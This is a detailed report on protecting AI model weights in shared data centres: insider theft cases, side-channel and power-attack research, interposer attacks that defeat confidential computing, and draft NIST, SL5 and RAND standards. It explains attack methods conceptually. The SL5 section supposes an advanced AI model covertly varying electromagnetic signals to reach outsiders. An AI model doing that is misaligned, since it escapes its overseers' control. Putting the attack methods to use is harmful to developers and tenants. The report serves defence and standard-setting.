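The best-documented insider theft of AI secrets did not require access to a data centre. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The trade secrets in the case concerned Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that coordinates thousands of chips, not model weights.

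Ding copied material into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid detection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese engineer accused of stealing Google's GPU and TPU secrets*. Google questioned him in December 2023, about 19 months after he started copying.

The same method would be impractical for copying terabytes of weights, and a limit on outgoing data would be more likely to stop a transfer of that size. Ding's case still shows how long an employee with legitimate access can go unnoticed, even at a company with strong security and full control of its own network.

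Prosecutors also alleged that Ding had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China so that he would appear to be in the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. A badge record shows only where the card was used, so a tenant that relies on door logs should match them with camera footage or biometric checks.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but left the trade-secret convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison and two years of supervised release, according to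 NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reported that Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine.

Ding was appealing as of 19 October 2026, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the US government has also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him. In a separate 2026 case, a grand jury indicted three engineers for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. That case, like Ding's, concerns people accused of stealing from technology companies rather than from another tenant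 in a data centre.

### The cases side by side

The table assigns responsibility to whoever ran the control that failed, which is not a finding of legal liability.

| Case | Insider's employer | Control that failed | Responsible party | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDS and STT GDC, 2021–2023 | No known insider | Protection of portal logins; removal of a former employee's access | Operators; one customer for the old account | Unclear; about 16 months from first warning to forced resets |
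| C I Host, 2007 | No proven insider | Walls; protection of night staff | Operator | Immediate for the operator; days or longer for some tenants |
| Verizon, London, 2007 | No known insider | Identity check at the entrance | Operator | About an hour |
| Verizon, Denmark, 2007 | None; a former customer | Entry control | Verizon or Telia | Not public |
| Easynet, 2006 | Unknown | Control of swipe cards | Operator, possibly with a tenant | Not public |
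| Wisetek, plea in 2025 | Disposal contractor | Custody of devices before destruction | Contractor | Not public |
| Government data host, 2025 | Hosting company, until dismissal | Staff screening; removal of access | Hosting company | Not public |
| Super Micro, charges in 2026 | Server maker | Checks on the buyer | Server maker and its auditors | Not public |
| Google, 2022–2023 | AI developer | Monitoring of copied files | AI developer | About 19 months |

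### Why so few cases become public

None of these cases shows a neighbouring tenant stealing model weights. The Danish theft comes closest, but the intruder was a former customer taking back seized equipment.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence that thefts of model weights do not happen. The robberies became public largely because equipment disappeared and services failed. Someone who copies weights leaves the original in place and the service running, so the victim may never notice. A victim that does notice may prefer not to tell investors, customers or competitors.

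Tenants can also have a reason to avoid criticising the operator. In May 2004 thieves took network cards from a Verizon building in Manhattan that competing carriers shared. According to a detective cited in *N.Y. Net Theft Raises Questions* (Solheim, 2004), the surveillance cameras were not working. The affected carriers played down the theft, and Solheim's sources said they feared that too much criticism could get them thrown out of such buildings. An AI developer that cannot easily find as much electrical power elsewhere may feel similar pressure.

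The lack of public reports does not rule out several thefts. If each theft had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, independently of the others, there would be a 59% chance of hearing about none of five thefts. It would take 29 thefts for that chance to fall below 5%. If half of all thefts became public, five thefts would be enough to bring it below 5%. Nobody knows the real rate, and it is probably lower for copied data than for stolen servers.

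Because of the lack of cases, a developer cannot say that neighbouring tenants are known to steal weights, or estimate the yearly probability of such a theft. The recorded cases give much better support for protecting portal logins, checking people who claim authority, removing access promptly and controlling the disposal of drives. A developer that wants its landlord to pay for solid cage walls has to argue from how easily a neighbour could reach the servers and how much a theft would cost.

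## Experiments on what a neighbour or a person at the rack can obtain

Recorded cases show little about the risk from neighbouring tenants, but researchers have tested what such a tenant could learn or damage. A tenant can track other tenants' power use through heat, voltage or sound, and may be able to overload the building's power or cooling. None of these experiments recovered data from a neighbour's servers. Someone who can open a server can do far more. In 2025, researchers used cheap hardware to defeat confidential computing, which is supposed to protect data even from whoever runs the machine.

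### Why operators sell more power than they have

*Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (Islam, Ren and Wierman, 2017) puts an operator's cost for power equipment at about $10 to $25 per watt of capacity. Tenants rarely all use their full allowance at once, so operators commonly sell about 120% of the capacity they have built. In a room with 200 kW of capacity, for example, tenants may be paying for a total of 240 kW.

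Operators limit the risk through contracts that typically restrict a tenant's normal use to 80% of its allowance and permit full use only occasionally. If every tenant in the example kept to 80%, together they would draw 192 kW. An overload that lasts several minutes can trip a circuit breaker and cut the power. A company that owns all the servers in its data centre can slow them down to prevent this, but a colocation operator has no control over its tenants' machines and would break its own contract if it cut off a tenant that had kept to the rules.

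In a power attack, a malicious tenant waits until its neighbours are using a lot of power and then runs its own servers at their full allowance, which the contract permits for short periods. The attacker has to time this well, but only the operator can read the neighbours' power meters. Mohammad Islam and Shaolei Ren, then both at the University of California, Riverside, worked with colleagues on three studies of physical side channels that could reveal the neighbours' power use.

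### Heat, voltage and sound

Servers turn almost all their power into heat, and some of the hot air drifts to nearby racks. The 2017 study simulated the airflow in a 200 kW room with 48 racks, six of which belonged to the attacker. The attacker read six temperature sensors every ten seconds and used a statistical filter to estimate its neighbours' total power use. It needed the filter because a busy rack close by affects the sensors much more than one across the room. An attacker that just waited for warm air caught only 3.9% of the opportunities.

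*Ohm's Law in Data Centers* (Islam and Ren, 2018) reports an experiment on 13 Dell servers. A modern server's power supply leaves a faint high-frequency voltage ripple on the power line, which grows as the server draws more power. Another tenant on the same line can measure it. Over 12 hours, the ripple followed the load of each of three neighbours with a correlation of 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match.

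The researchers could tell the neighbours apart because each one's power supplies produced a slightly different frequency. If several tenants used the same model of server, their signals would be harder to separate. An attacker who only wants to cause an overload doesn't need to separate them, since the total is enough.

Large data centres distribute power in three phases, but the test bed did not, so Islam and Ren made 50 copies of their recordings, added random variation and simulated a three-phase system with 1,950 servers. The timing became slightly less accurate, and the attacker needed a rack in each of three groups of servers.

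The third study used the noise of cooling fans, which spin faster when servers work harder. *Why Some Like It Loud* (Islam, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with four microphones in a small university data centre. A rack of 20 servers acted as one neighbour, and two loudspeakers playing recorded fan noise acted as two more neighbours. Software filtered out the noise of the air conditioning and separated the rest into several sources.

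| | Heat (2017) | Voltage (2018) | Sound (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Airflow simulation | 13 servers | One rack and two loudspeakers |
| Capacity built / sold | 200 / 240 kW | 1.25 / 1.5 kW | 13 / 15.6 kW |
| Attacker's share of capacity sold | 12.5% | 13% | 14% |
| Maximum time spent attacking | 10% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Opportunities caught | 54% | 64% | 54% |
| Attacks that caused an overload | 53% | 50% | 48% |
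| Range | Several metres | The shared power circuit | Several metres |
| Delay | A minute or more | About a second | A minute or more |

In these studies, an attack counted as successful if it overloaded the system for at least five minutes. In the two from 2018, an attacker guessing at random when to attack would have succeeded only about 7% of the time. Using the side channels raised the success rate to about half.

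The three results are only partly independent, because the studies share two researchers, the 120% assumption and the same records of computer workloads, which came from Facebook, Baidu and two research computing centres. The 2018 studies produced their year-long results by cutting a recording of a day or less into pieces and shuffling them. No one tested an attack in a commercial data centre or caused a real outage.

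The voltage study is probably the best evidence of leakage, because it measured real servers and the signal it studied travels furthest. But its servers were tiny by AI standards, and the test bed's entire capacity of 1.25 kW would not run a single H100.

### What the overloads could cost

In the heat study, Islam and colleagues estimated that power attacks on a 1 MW site would cost the operator and its tenants between $4.5 million and $22.2 million a year. The estimate in the sound study was lower, at $3.5 million to $15.6 million, because it was based on overloads for 3.5% of the time instead of 5%. The voltage study used the same lower estimate. The low end of each range is for a site with two complete power systems, and the high end is for a site with spares for only some of its equipment.

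An overload does not by itself cut the power at a fully duplicated site. But if one of the two systems fails during the overload, the other can't carry the whole load. The heat study calculated that expected downtime at such a site would rise from about 26 minutes a year to 6.6 hours.

These figures assume that the attacker can continue all year. If each overload lasts ten minutes, 5% of a year is more than 2,600 overloads, or about seven a day. An operator that meters every tenant would probably notice the same tenant reaching its limit at the worst moments, especially after the first outage. The cost estimates are therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast. They also rely on a survey of outages at ordinary data centres, but an AI developer's losses would be the training done since its last checkpoint, or the income from a service that it couldn't move to another site.

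A serious competitor or a state could afford the attack. In the heat study's 200 kW room, it would cost between $49,000 and $309,000 a year in rent, electricity and servers, depending on how much capacity the attacker bought.

The 80% limit could offer more protection. In the heat study, the attacker had bought 30 kW and its neighbours 210 kW. If the neighbours had all stayed at 80%, they would have used 168 kW, and the attacker's full 30 kW would have brought the total to only 198 kW. The attack could succeed only when the neighbours also exceeded their normal limit. An operator could prevent it by restricting how many tenants may exceed 80% at once, but the tenants would have to accept that in their contracts.

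### Overheating a small shared site

Operators also use power meters to estimate how much heat each tenant produces. In 2018, Shao, Islam and Ren pointed out in *A First Look at Thermal Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* that a server drawing on an internal battery uses more power, and so produces more heat, than the meter shows. They simulated an 8 kW site where the attacker paid for 2 kW but ran its servers at 5 kW. Within three minutes, the air entering the servers had warmed from 27°C to about 33°C.

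Shao, Islam and Ren published a fuller study, *Heat Behind the Meter*, in 2021. They again simulated an 8 kW site, this time with an attacker that paid for a tenth of the capacity. Repeated attacks with 1 kW of hidden heat forced the servers to slow down for more than 3% of the year. They estimated the cost to the other tenants at over $60,000 a year, roughly 80% of what those tenants paid for their space and servers. In a single stronger attack, 3 kW of hidden heat raised the incoming air to 45°C, the temperature at which the site shut down automatically.

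Shao and colleagues compared their heat model with measurements from a 14-server prototype, and temperatures rose in much the same way in both. But they say that operators can detect and stop these attacks fairly easily. An operator can inspect servers for batteries when they arrive, or measure the hot air leaving each one.

The danger to a frontier developer seems small. An 8 kW site has power for only five H100s, far too few to run the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. The attack could also work at a larger site, but the attacker would need to bring in many more batteries unnoticed.

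### What leaks and what doesn't

The experiments revealed when other tenants' servers were busy and how heavily they were loaded. A competitor might use this to estimate when a developer starts a training run, how large the run is and whether it crashes. None of the researchers tried to find out what the servers were computing, let alone recover model weights.

These methods seem far too slow to copy a large model. Islam and Ren's method produces about one reading a second, and the 2 TB version of the trillion-parameter model contains 16 trillion bits. Even if every reading revealed 16 bits of the weights, copying them all would take more than 31,000 years.

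Encryption keys are far smaller than model weights, and a key may be only 256 bits long. Researchers have long been able to extract keys from some devices by measuring a chip's power use at close range. A neighbour on a shared power line receives a much cruder signal, mixed with the noise of every other server on the circuit. The power studies did not test whether anyone could recover a key from that signal.

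### Larger load swings and liquid cooling

*Rented Oscillations* (2026) models a shared data centre using power measurements from the training of language models. In each training job, power use repeatedly rises sharply while the GPUs compute and falls sharply while they wait for data. This regular pattern should make a training run easier for a neighbour to recognise, although the paper is about the stability of the power supply, not spying.

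The swings also make it riskier to oversell power. Operators rely on tenants' peaks falling at different times, and the swings from independent training jobs partly cancel out. *Rented Oscillations* considers tenants that synchronise their jobs so that the swings add up. Rapid swings could disturb the power supply even if they never cause the five-minute overload that the earlier studies looked for. However, a tenant that trains around the clock leaves the operator with less unused power to sell twice.

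An attacker may not need its own servers in the building. *Bit2Watt* (2026) examines how someone could disturb a data centre's power by renting GPUs from a cloud company. Cloud software tends to put the parts of a large job on nearby machines so that they can communicate quickly, which also concentrates the power swings in one place. According to the paper, an attack may take only a few minutes, and GPUs rent for $0.39 to $2.99 per hour. Renting 1,000 of them for ten minutes would therefore cost between $65 and $500. But a cloud company can limit or move a customer's job, which a colocation operator can't.

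None of the heat, voltage and sound studies tested liquid cooling. Liquid carries heat away through pipes, so there is less hot air to drift between racks and less work for the fans. This should make the heat and sound channels much weaker. The voltage channel would probably remain, because it comes from the power supplies. An attacker might still be able to overload a cooling system that several tenants share.

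Islam and Ren suggest that the voltage channel would disappear if data centres converted alternating current to direct current before it reached the servers. In 2018 they did not expect this soon, because every server would need a new power supply. The demands of AI may speed up the change. In 2025 Nvidia announced that it was developing direct-current distribution for AI data centres.

### Defences against a neighbour

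Most of these defences are in the operator's hands.

| Problem | Defence | Who can apply it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat reveals power use | Enclose the hot or cold aisles | Operator | Difficult when tenants' racks differ |
| Sound reveals power use | Search for hidden microphones | Operator | Small microphones are easy to miss |
| Voltage reveals power use | Filter the power lines or add electrical noise | Operator | Weakens the signal but may not remove it |
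| A tenant overloads the power | Sell less capacity, add backup equipment and look for suspicious peaks | Operator | High cost; the attacker may be within its contract |
| Batteries add hidden heat | Inspect servers on arrival and measure outgoing air | Operator | Extra equipment and staff time |
| Rented GPUs cause power swings | Limit large jobs or spread them out | GPU cloud | Slower jobs for honest customers |
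| An outage interrupts training | Save checkpoints often | Developer | Extra storage and some lost time |

Aisle enclosures are the most attractive of these defences because they also save energy. An industry survey cited in the heat study found that about 20% of data centres had none. Enclosures that cut the drifting heat by 90% made the simulated attacker less accurate, but still better than chance. Draft AI security standards also propose shielding and power conditioning.

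A tenant's best option is to avoid sharing a power circuit. A large tenant can ask for its own power distribution unit, the equipment that supplies a group of racks. This would largely remove the voltage channel, though an overload further up the power system could still affect the tenant. A smaller tenant can at least ask how much the operator oversells the circuit and whether it inspects other tenants' servers when they arrive.

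### What confidential computing promises

A person who can open the server has more direct ways to obtain data than inferring it from power use. Confidential computing is the main technical protection for data in use, and its guarantees are strongest against other software on the machine.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how confidential computing works on a server with Intel processors and recent Nvidia GPUs. The processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine with keys that the host's operating system never has. The links between the processor and the GPUs, and between the GPUs themselves, are also encrypted. Before sending any secrets, the customer can check signed attestations from the Intel and Nvidia chips that show what is running.

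A developer can protect its weights on a rented server by storing them encrypted and releasing the key only after the server passes attestation. If the system works, the GPU cloud's administrators can stop the machine but can't read the weights.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

Three research projects broke parts of this protection in 2025, all using an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. To install one, the attacker has to open the server and remove a module, which normally means switching the machine off. The researchers also assumed that the attacker controls the host's software, because confidential computing is supposed to be safe even if the host is hostile.

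| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer type |
| Equipment cost, by the researchers' account | About $50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Protection that failed | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX; AMD SEV-SNP |
| How attestation failed | False assurance about an AMD virtual machine | Theft of an Intel attestation key | Theft of Intel keys that support attestation |

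SGX protects part of a program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. TEE.fail matters most for AI because current AI servers generally use DDR5. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's system, lists TEE.fail and Battering RAM as papers from the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, so both have been peer reviewed.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the attacks all work because the processor produces the same encrypted result whenever it writes the same data to the same memory address. TEE.fail infers secrets from these repetitions in the encrypted traffic. Battering RAM instead makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that Battering RAM got past a check for this trick that runs only when the machine starts.

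Manufacturers would have to change the encryption hardware inside the processor to fix this. An older version of SGX for consumer computers resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

Stolen attestation keys are particularly dangerous because the attacker need not go near the developer's servers. He can buy a genuine processor, extract its key at home and use the key to make an unprotected machine appear protected. A developer that accepts any valid Intel attestation might then send its decryption key to that machine. The TEE.fail researchers reported that they could undermine the protection of Nvidia's GPUs in a similar way, because that protection depends partly on the processor's attestation.

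A developer can reduce this risk by accepting attestations only from machines that it knows are in a guarded building. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) is about assuring customers which data centre a confidential virtual machine runs in. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation, as well as the manufacturer, vouch for the machine. A tenant that owns its servers can keep its own list of these machines, while a cloud customer needs the cloud company to provide one. The list doesn't help if someone has extracted a key from a machine on it.

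### A software attack on older AMD processors

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a 2026 attack that needs no interposer. The researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation of server chips. The chip derives its attestation key from this secret, so someone who has it can falsely claim that a machine is running the latest secure software.

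Cage doors and seals do little against this attack, because a person with enough control of the host can carry it out remotely. AMD is responsible for any repair to the chip or its software. A developer can protect itself sooner by refusing to send weights to servers with Milan processors. The result applies only to that generation, so it doesn't show that newer AMD chips have the same flaw.

### What encryption still achieves

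Encryption is still useful despite the 2025 attacks. The attacks require skill, time and the right access, and ordinary disk encryption doesn't depend on the protections that failed.

| Person | What encryption achieves | What someone still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen drive | Makes the data unreadable without the key | The tenant keeps the key away from the server |
| Curious technician with no login | Prevents casual reading of drives and memory | The tenant locks down ports and watches for new devices |
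| Attacker who controls the host's software | Keeps the virtual machine's memory unreadable if the chip is sound | The cloud company installs updates; the developer checks attestations |
| Person with an interposer and control of the host | May fail to protect memory and attestation keys | Whoever guards the server prevents or detects the installation |

The weights are harder to reach once they are in the GPU. An H100's memory is in the same package as the chip, so nobody can insert an interposer under it as they can with an ordinary memory module. But the weights may pass through the server's main memory on the way to the GPU, and the key that decrypts them may be in main memory too.

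An operator's technician could install an interposer, but to use it without a login, he would probably need a partner who controls the software. A GPU cloud's employee may have both physical access and control of the software. This is a problem for a developer that chose confidential computing to avoid having to trust the cloud's staff.

### Who has to guard the rack

Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 research by saying that such attacks are outside their threat models, meaning the dangers their products are designed to resist. AMD has added defences against some aspects of memory attacks, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, but does not promise protection against someone with an interposer.

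This position is reasonable for a chip maker, because it can't control who enters a data centre and stronger memory encryption would probably slow its processors. But its promise to the developer then holds only if someone else keeps intruders away from the hardware. In a colocation building, the tenant and the operator share that duty. A developer that rents from a GPU cloud depends on the cloud company to do the tenant's part, and needs evidence that it does.

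Memory replacement deserves the closest supervision because it is a routine remote-hands job that gives the technician a good reason to switch off the server, open it and handle the modules. The tenant should send an employee or watch on video, and inspect the slots before the technician closes the case. The tenant should also inspect new and repaired servers on arrival, since someone could have installed an interposer earlier.

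Many servers have a sensor that records when someone opens the case. If nobody ordered the opening, that is as good a reason as a broken seal to withhold the decryption key until someone has inspected the machine. A fresh attestation cannot replace the inspection, because the attacker may have stolen the key that signs it.

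## Threat analyses and draft security standards for AI data centres

In the experiments, a neighbour learned only roughly how much power another tenant was using, while someone who could open a server got past its encryption. In a September 2026 Lawfare essay, Shah and Feldman argue that renting space in a building can give a company physical access to another tenant's servers, and that rival companies should be kept apart. Several organisations have also drafted security measures for AI data centres, but few of these deal directly with buildings that rivals share.

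### The case against sharing a building

Sara Shah is a former national security official at the US Department of Commerce, and Tal Feldman built AI tools for federal agencies. They note that American and Chinese companies rent space in the same data centres, and that Beijing's intelligence laws apply to the Chinese companies. Someone with regular access to the building could get past the keycard doors, cameras and access logs, then hide a surveillance device near the target's servers or replace a component with one that sends information elsewhere. Shah and Feldman think this would take much less effort than a complicated hack.

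The danger is expected to be greatest overseas, where American regulators have little authority. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are spending billions of dollars on data centres in Southeast Asia, and American companies are looking for space in the same markets. Vacancies have been close to zero for three years, so tenants take whatever space they can get.

Some of the essay's claims are well supported. Operators' documents show that companies share halls and even rows. Some American and Chinese companies probably do so, although the essay doesn't name a building where this happens. China's intelligence laws create a duty to help the state, but that duty is not evidence that the state has asked any tenant to spy on a neighbour.

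The claim that a tenant could easily get past the doors is believable if the target rents a cabinet in a shared row with a three-digit lock, but much less so if it rents a private hall. Judging by the experiments, a hidden device would achieve less than the essay implies. Altering a component is a more serious threat. The 2025 attacks on confidential computing worked this way, though the attacker also needed control of the server's software.

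Shah and Feldman add that flaws in virtualisation software and GPUs sometimes let one tenant see into another's systems. This is a problem for cloud customers who share a machine, but not in itself for colocation tenants, who have their own machines. Flaws in the building's shared cooling and management systems matter more to colocation tenants.

The only real incident in the essay is the 2024 closure of a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. American officials feared that Beijing would use the facility for surveillance. The case shows that governments worry about who owns a data centre and where it is, but it didn't involve one tenant spying on another.

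The essay's figures for colocation are unsourced and weaker still. The first, more than 90 per cent, is a share of "public" sites, but Shah and Feldman do not define "public". If it means data centres that rent space to outsiders, the figure is high almost by definition. The second, a fifth of the world's computing capacity, is more useful, but it covers computers of every kind.

Most of the essay's remedies concern owners and equipment. The US government could block foreign ownership of data centres or ban certain foreign equipment inside them, but neither step would stop a Chinese company from renting a cabinet in an American-owned building. The Department of Commerce drafted restrictions on Chinese equipment, but the Trump administration shelved them in early 2026.

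They also make two proposals that would do more to reduce the risk from neighbouring tenants. Regulators would set minimum standards for access, staff screening and hardware checks at sites with sensitive AI projects, and AI developers would find out who their neighbours are. Checking the neighbours is sensible, but a tenant list would not expose a front company, or an engineer at a respectable firm who also works for a foreign government. A developer should therefore choose its walls and locks as if any neighbour could be hostile.

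### Whether dedicated buildings remove the problem

One objection to concerns about cross-tenant risk is that the most valuable models don't share data centres with other tenants. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, training the most advanced models takes massive clusters of chips in large data centres with huge amounts of electricity. A frontier training run is therefore unlikely to run alongside a competitor's workloads, as the data on the largest sites also suggested.

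The objection is weaker for finished models, because inference is more likely than training to share a building with other tenants. Brookings notes that training used to dominate spending on computing, but that inference and continuing research seem to account for a growing share. A dedicated building also doesn't protect against a contractor who replaces a server part. That risk is the more convincing half of Shah and Feldman's argument.

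Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from automating the developer's own research, more than from serving customers. If they are right, a developer could run its most sensitive model only in a dedicated building and serve less capable ones from shared data centres. Other tenants would then threaten mainly the less capable models, which may still be worth stealing.

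### What NIST's draft covers

On 27 July 2026 NIST published the first public draft of SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The US government's AI Action Plan had called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The draft analyses how AI data centres differ from scientific supercomputers, for which NIST had already written security guidance with national laboratories, companies and universities. It is a desk analysis and reports no new tests.

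Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing environment into four zones: computing, data storage, access for users and administrators, and management. Their "tenants" are mostly customers who share these systems, not companies that rent floor space. Several customers may even use fractions of the same GPU. The threats that Guo and Tomlinson list include:

- data leaking from one customer to another, including through side channels;
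- a customer slowing down others by using too much of a shared resource;
- deliberate attacks through power or heat;
- tampering with the physical infrastructure.

Data can also leak if nobody properly clears a GPU's memory between customers. The next customer may be able to read what is left, which could include part of a model. Another weak point is the baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators monitor and restart a server remotely. It works independently of the server's operating system and can change the server's firmware, the basic software that starts the machine. An attacker who controls this processor can leave malicious code that remains even after the hard drive is replaced. A developer that does not own the servers depends on its GPU cloud to prevent both problems.

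The draft's short account of insiders covers employees, contractors and administrators who steal, sabotage or accidentally expose models and data. Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous AI agents as insiders, because these agents act inside the system with access that someone has given them. Guo and Tomlinson don't separate the developer's staff from the cloud company's, so a reader cannot tell which company should vet or monitor which staff.

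Their most useful idea is a three-way "Trust Dilemma". Users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights and algorithms, and the operator wants to protect the data centre from malicious code and from attacks by its own customers. These aims conflict because the easiest way for an operator to look for malicious code is to inspect what customers run, which users and model owners want to hide. Confidential computing helps them hide it, but makes it harder for the operator to check.

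The "operator" in the dilemma is the company that runs the computers, typically a GPU cloud. In a colocation building there is often a fourth party, a separate company that may control the doors, guards and cooling. Guo and Tomlinson write that confidential computing isolates data even from data centre operators. After the 2025 attacks, this is safe to assume only if someone controls who can open the machines.

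The draft does not cover that control. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling systems, the supply chain and personnel to a "correlative initiative", without giving its title or publication date. Comments on the draft closed on 25 September 2026, and the final version may differ. For now, a tenant can't use the draft to settle who should escort a chiller engineer or how far a cage wall should extend below the floor.

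The draft's main suggestions are continuous checks on every user and device, detailed logs, hardware that verifies software before it runs, and human approval for critical actions. Some high-security sites could also limit the rate at which data enters and leaves. These measures are reasonable, but they do little to address the risk from someone physically present among the server racks.

Companies don't have to follow NIST's draft. However, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that earlier NIST publications became requirements in federal contracts and that this one could too. The alert also finds that the draft treats security as a shared responsibility but puts more emphasis on operators' obligations. Wiley Rein helps clients submit comments to NIST, so it has an interest in making the draft sound important, but its examples of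 earlier publications support its point about federal contracts.

### What the SL5 draft would require

The SL5 Task Force has gone much further into physical security. It published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026, after nine months of workshops and research. Thiergart and colleagues describe a small core team and a technical group of 100 people from AI developers, government and colocation providers. The Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that runs the project, gives a total of about 50 participants on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, so the group may have grown.

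The people thanked by name include the security chiefs of OpenAI and the GPU cloud Fluidstack, Anthropic's deputy security chief, and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. Nobody on the list is identified as working for a colocation operator, even though the standard would change how such operators do their jobs. The list was unfinished, and being thanked did not mean that someone endorsed the text.

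The draft SL5 standard is meant to withstand attacks on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It adds requirements to NIST SP 800-53 and bases its building rules on those for rooms where American agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Version 0.1 concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as construction and new chips. The standard is intended to enable developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

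Any system with a network connection to the protected models must be inside a "Red Zone". Only people with the highest of five vetting levels may enter it without an escort, and two authorised people must be present. Everyone else, including vendors and people at the second-highest level, needs a continuous escort from someone at the highest level, and all their activities must be logged.

The difference from an ordinary cage is large:

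| Feature | Red Zone in the SL5 draft | Typical cage in a shared hall |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Continuous walls, floor and ceiling | Mesh walls, sometimes with gaps above or below |
| Entrance | Mantrap at every entry and exit | One door; any mantrap is at the building's entrance |
| Unescorted entry | Highest vetting level only | People the tenant names, and often the operator's staff |
| People inside | At least two who are authorised | One, unless the tenant orders a two-person rule |
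| Power | Dedicated equipment to block signals on the line | Often shared with neighbours |
| Wireless devices | None | Phones and laptops usually allowed |

Sensors must cover the entrances, and others must detect movement inside. The time allowed for responding to an alarm is 5 minutes for "open storage", where sensitive material is accessible outside approved containers, and 15 minutes for "closed storage", where it is locked in those containers while the room is empty.

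These categories suit paper files better than servers. A running GPU holds the weights in its memory and needs power, network cables and cooling, so it can't easily be kept in a government-approved safe. Thiergart and colleagues don't say whether a locked rack would count as a container, so a developer should plan for 5 minutes until they do.

It is also unclear how guards would meet that limit. The entry rule has no exception for emergencies, so a guard without the highest vetting level would need an escort even when responding to an alarm. Either some guards must have that level, or a vetted person must always be close enough to escort them in.

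Racks that process the protected models must also reduce electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. A capable state could otherwise use the signals to extract information, and an advanced AI model might deliberately vary them to communicate with someone outside. The draft leaves open whether a weaker specification would be enough, and the experiments with ordinary neighbours don't show that a tenant needs shielding this strong.

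The draft also puts a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, but it doesn't set a figure. At about half a megabit per second, the 2 TB copy of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would take a year to transfer. The same connection could still carry roughly 10,000 English words a second, which might be enough for a model doing research inside one company, but not for a popular public service.

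### Other tenants and the people who would guard the zone

The draft allows other areas, called "Black Zones", in the same facility as a Red Zone, provided they have no network path to the protected models. Thiergart and colleagues don't say whether a Black Zone may belong to another company, so under the present wording a second tenant could rent the hall next door. That tenant could share the Red Zone's hall only if the developer built a complete room inside the hall.

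The draft leaves open whether the systems holding the weights need separation by rack, room or building, and it lists shared power, cooling and fire protection as another open question. If it ends up requiring separate buildings, the most sensitive models could no longer sit in ordinary colocation space. If a separate room is enough, a developer could convert a private hall, although the operator would still run the plant outside it.

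The draft is equally unclear about who would employ the vetted staff. It calls for "the organization", a term that seems to mean the AI developer, to assign a vetting level to every position. At the highest level, a person would give a detailed personal history, undergo interviews and fresh checks every 13 months, and accept close monitoring and restrictions on later jobs. A technician employed by the operator might reasonably object to accepting these conditions for one customer.

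A developer could instead supply the vetted people itself and have them escort the operator's technicians. This would give it more control but also a lot of work. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware fails daily, and sometimes hourly, in the largest AI data centres. Keeping two people on site around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, or between eight and nine full-time employees before allowing for holidays and sickness. Keeping an escort available for a second group of visitors would take more staff.

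The rule probably doesn't require two people to be in a room at all times, since the 15-minute alarm limit allows for unoccupied rooms. A small site could therefore manage with fewer staff by scheduling repairs together, but a failed server might then stay out of use for longer.

The developer's security chief or site manager would also certify that the zone meets the standard. Thiergart and colleagues question whether such self-certification is worth much compared with government approval. It is also weaker in a shared building, because the person who signs may have no authority over the operator's guards or the records of who entered the corridor.

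### RAND's measures from SL3 upwards

RAND's 2024 recommendations give less detail about doors but cover more of the developer's organisation. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six government specialists and two experts on insider threats. It had no interviewee category for data centre operators. It also held workshops where the experts could challenge one another's estimates. RAND presented the measures as a starting point, not a complete standard.

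| Level | Main measures against insiders | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Insider threat programme; approval from more than one person for sensitive actions; software that makes the weights hard to copy | 2 |
| SL4 | Occasional integrity tests of employees; a ban on third-party access | 4 |
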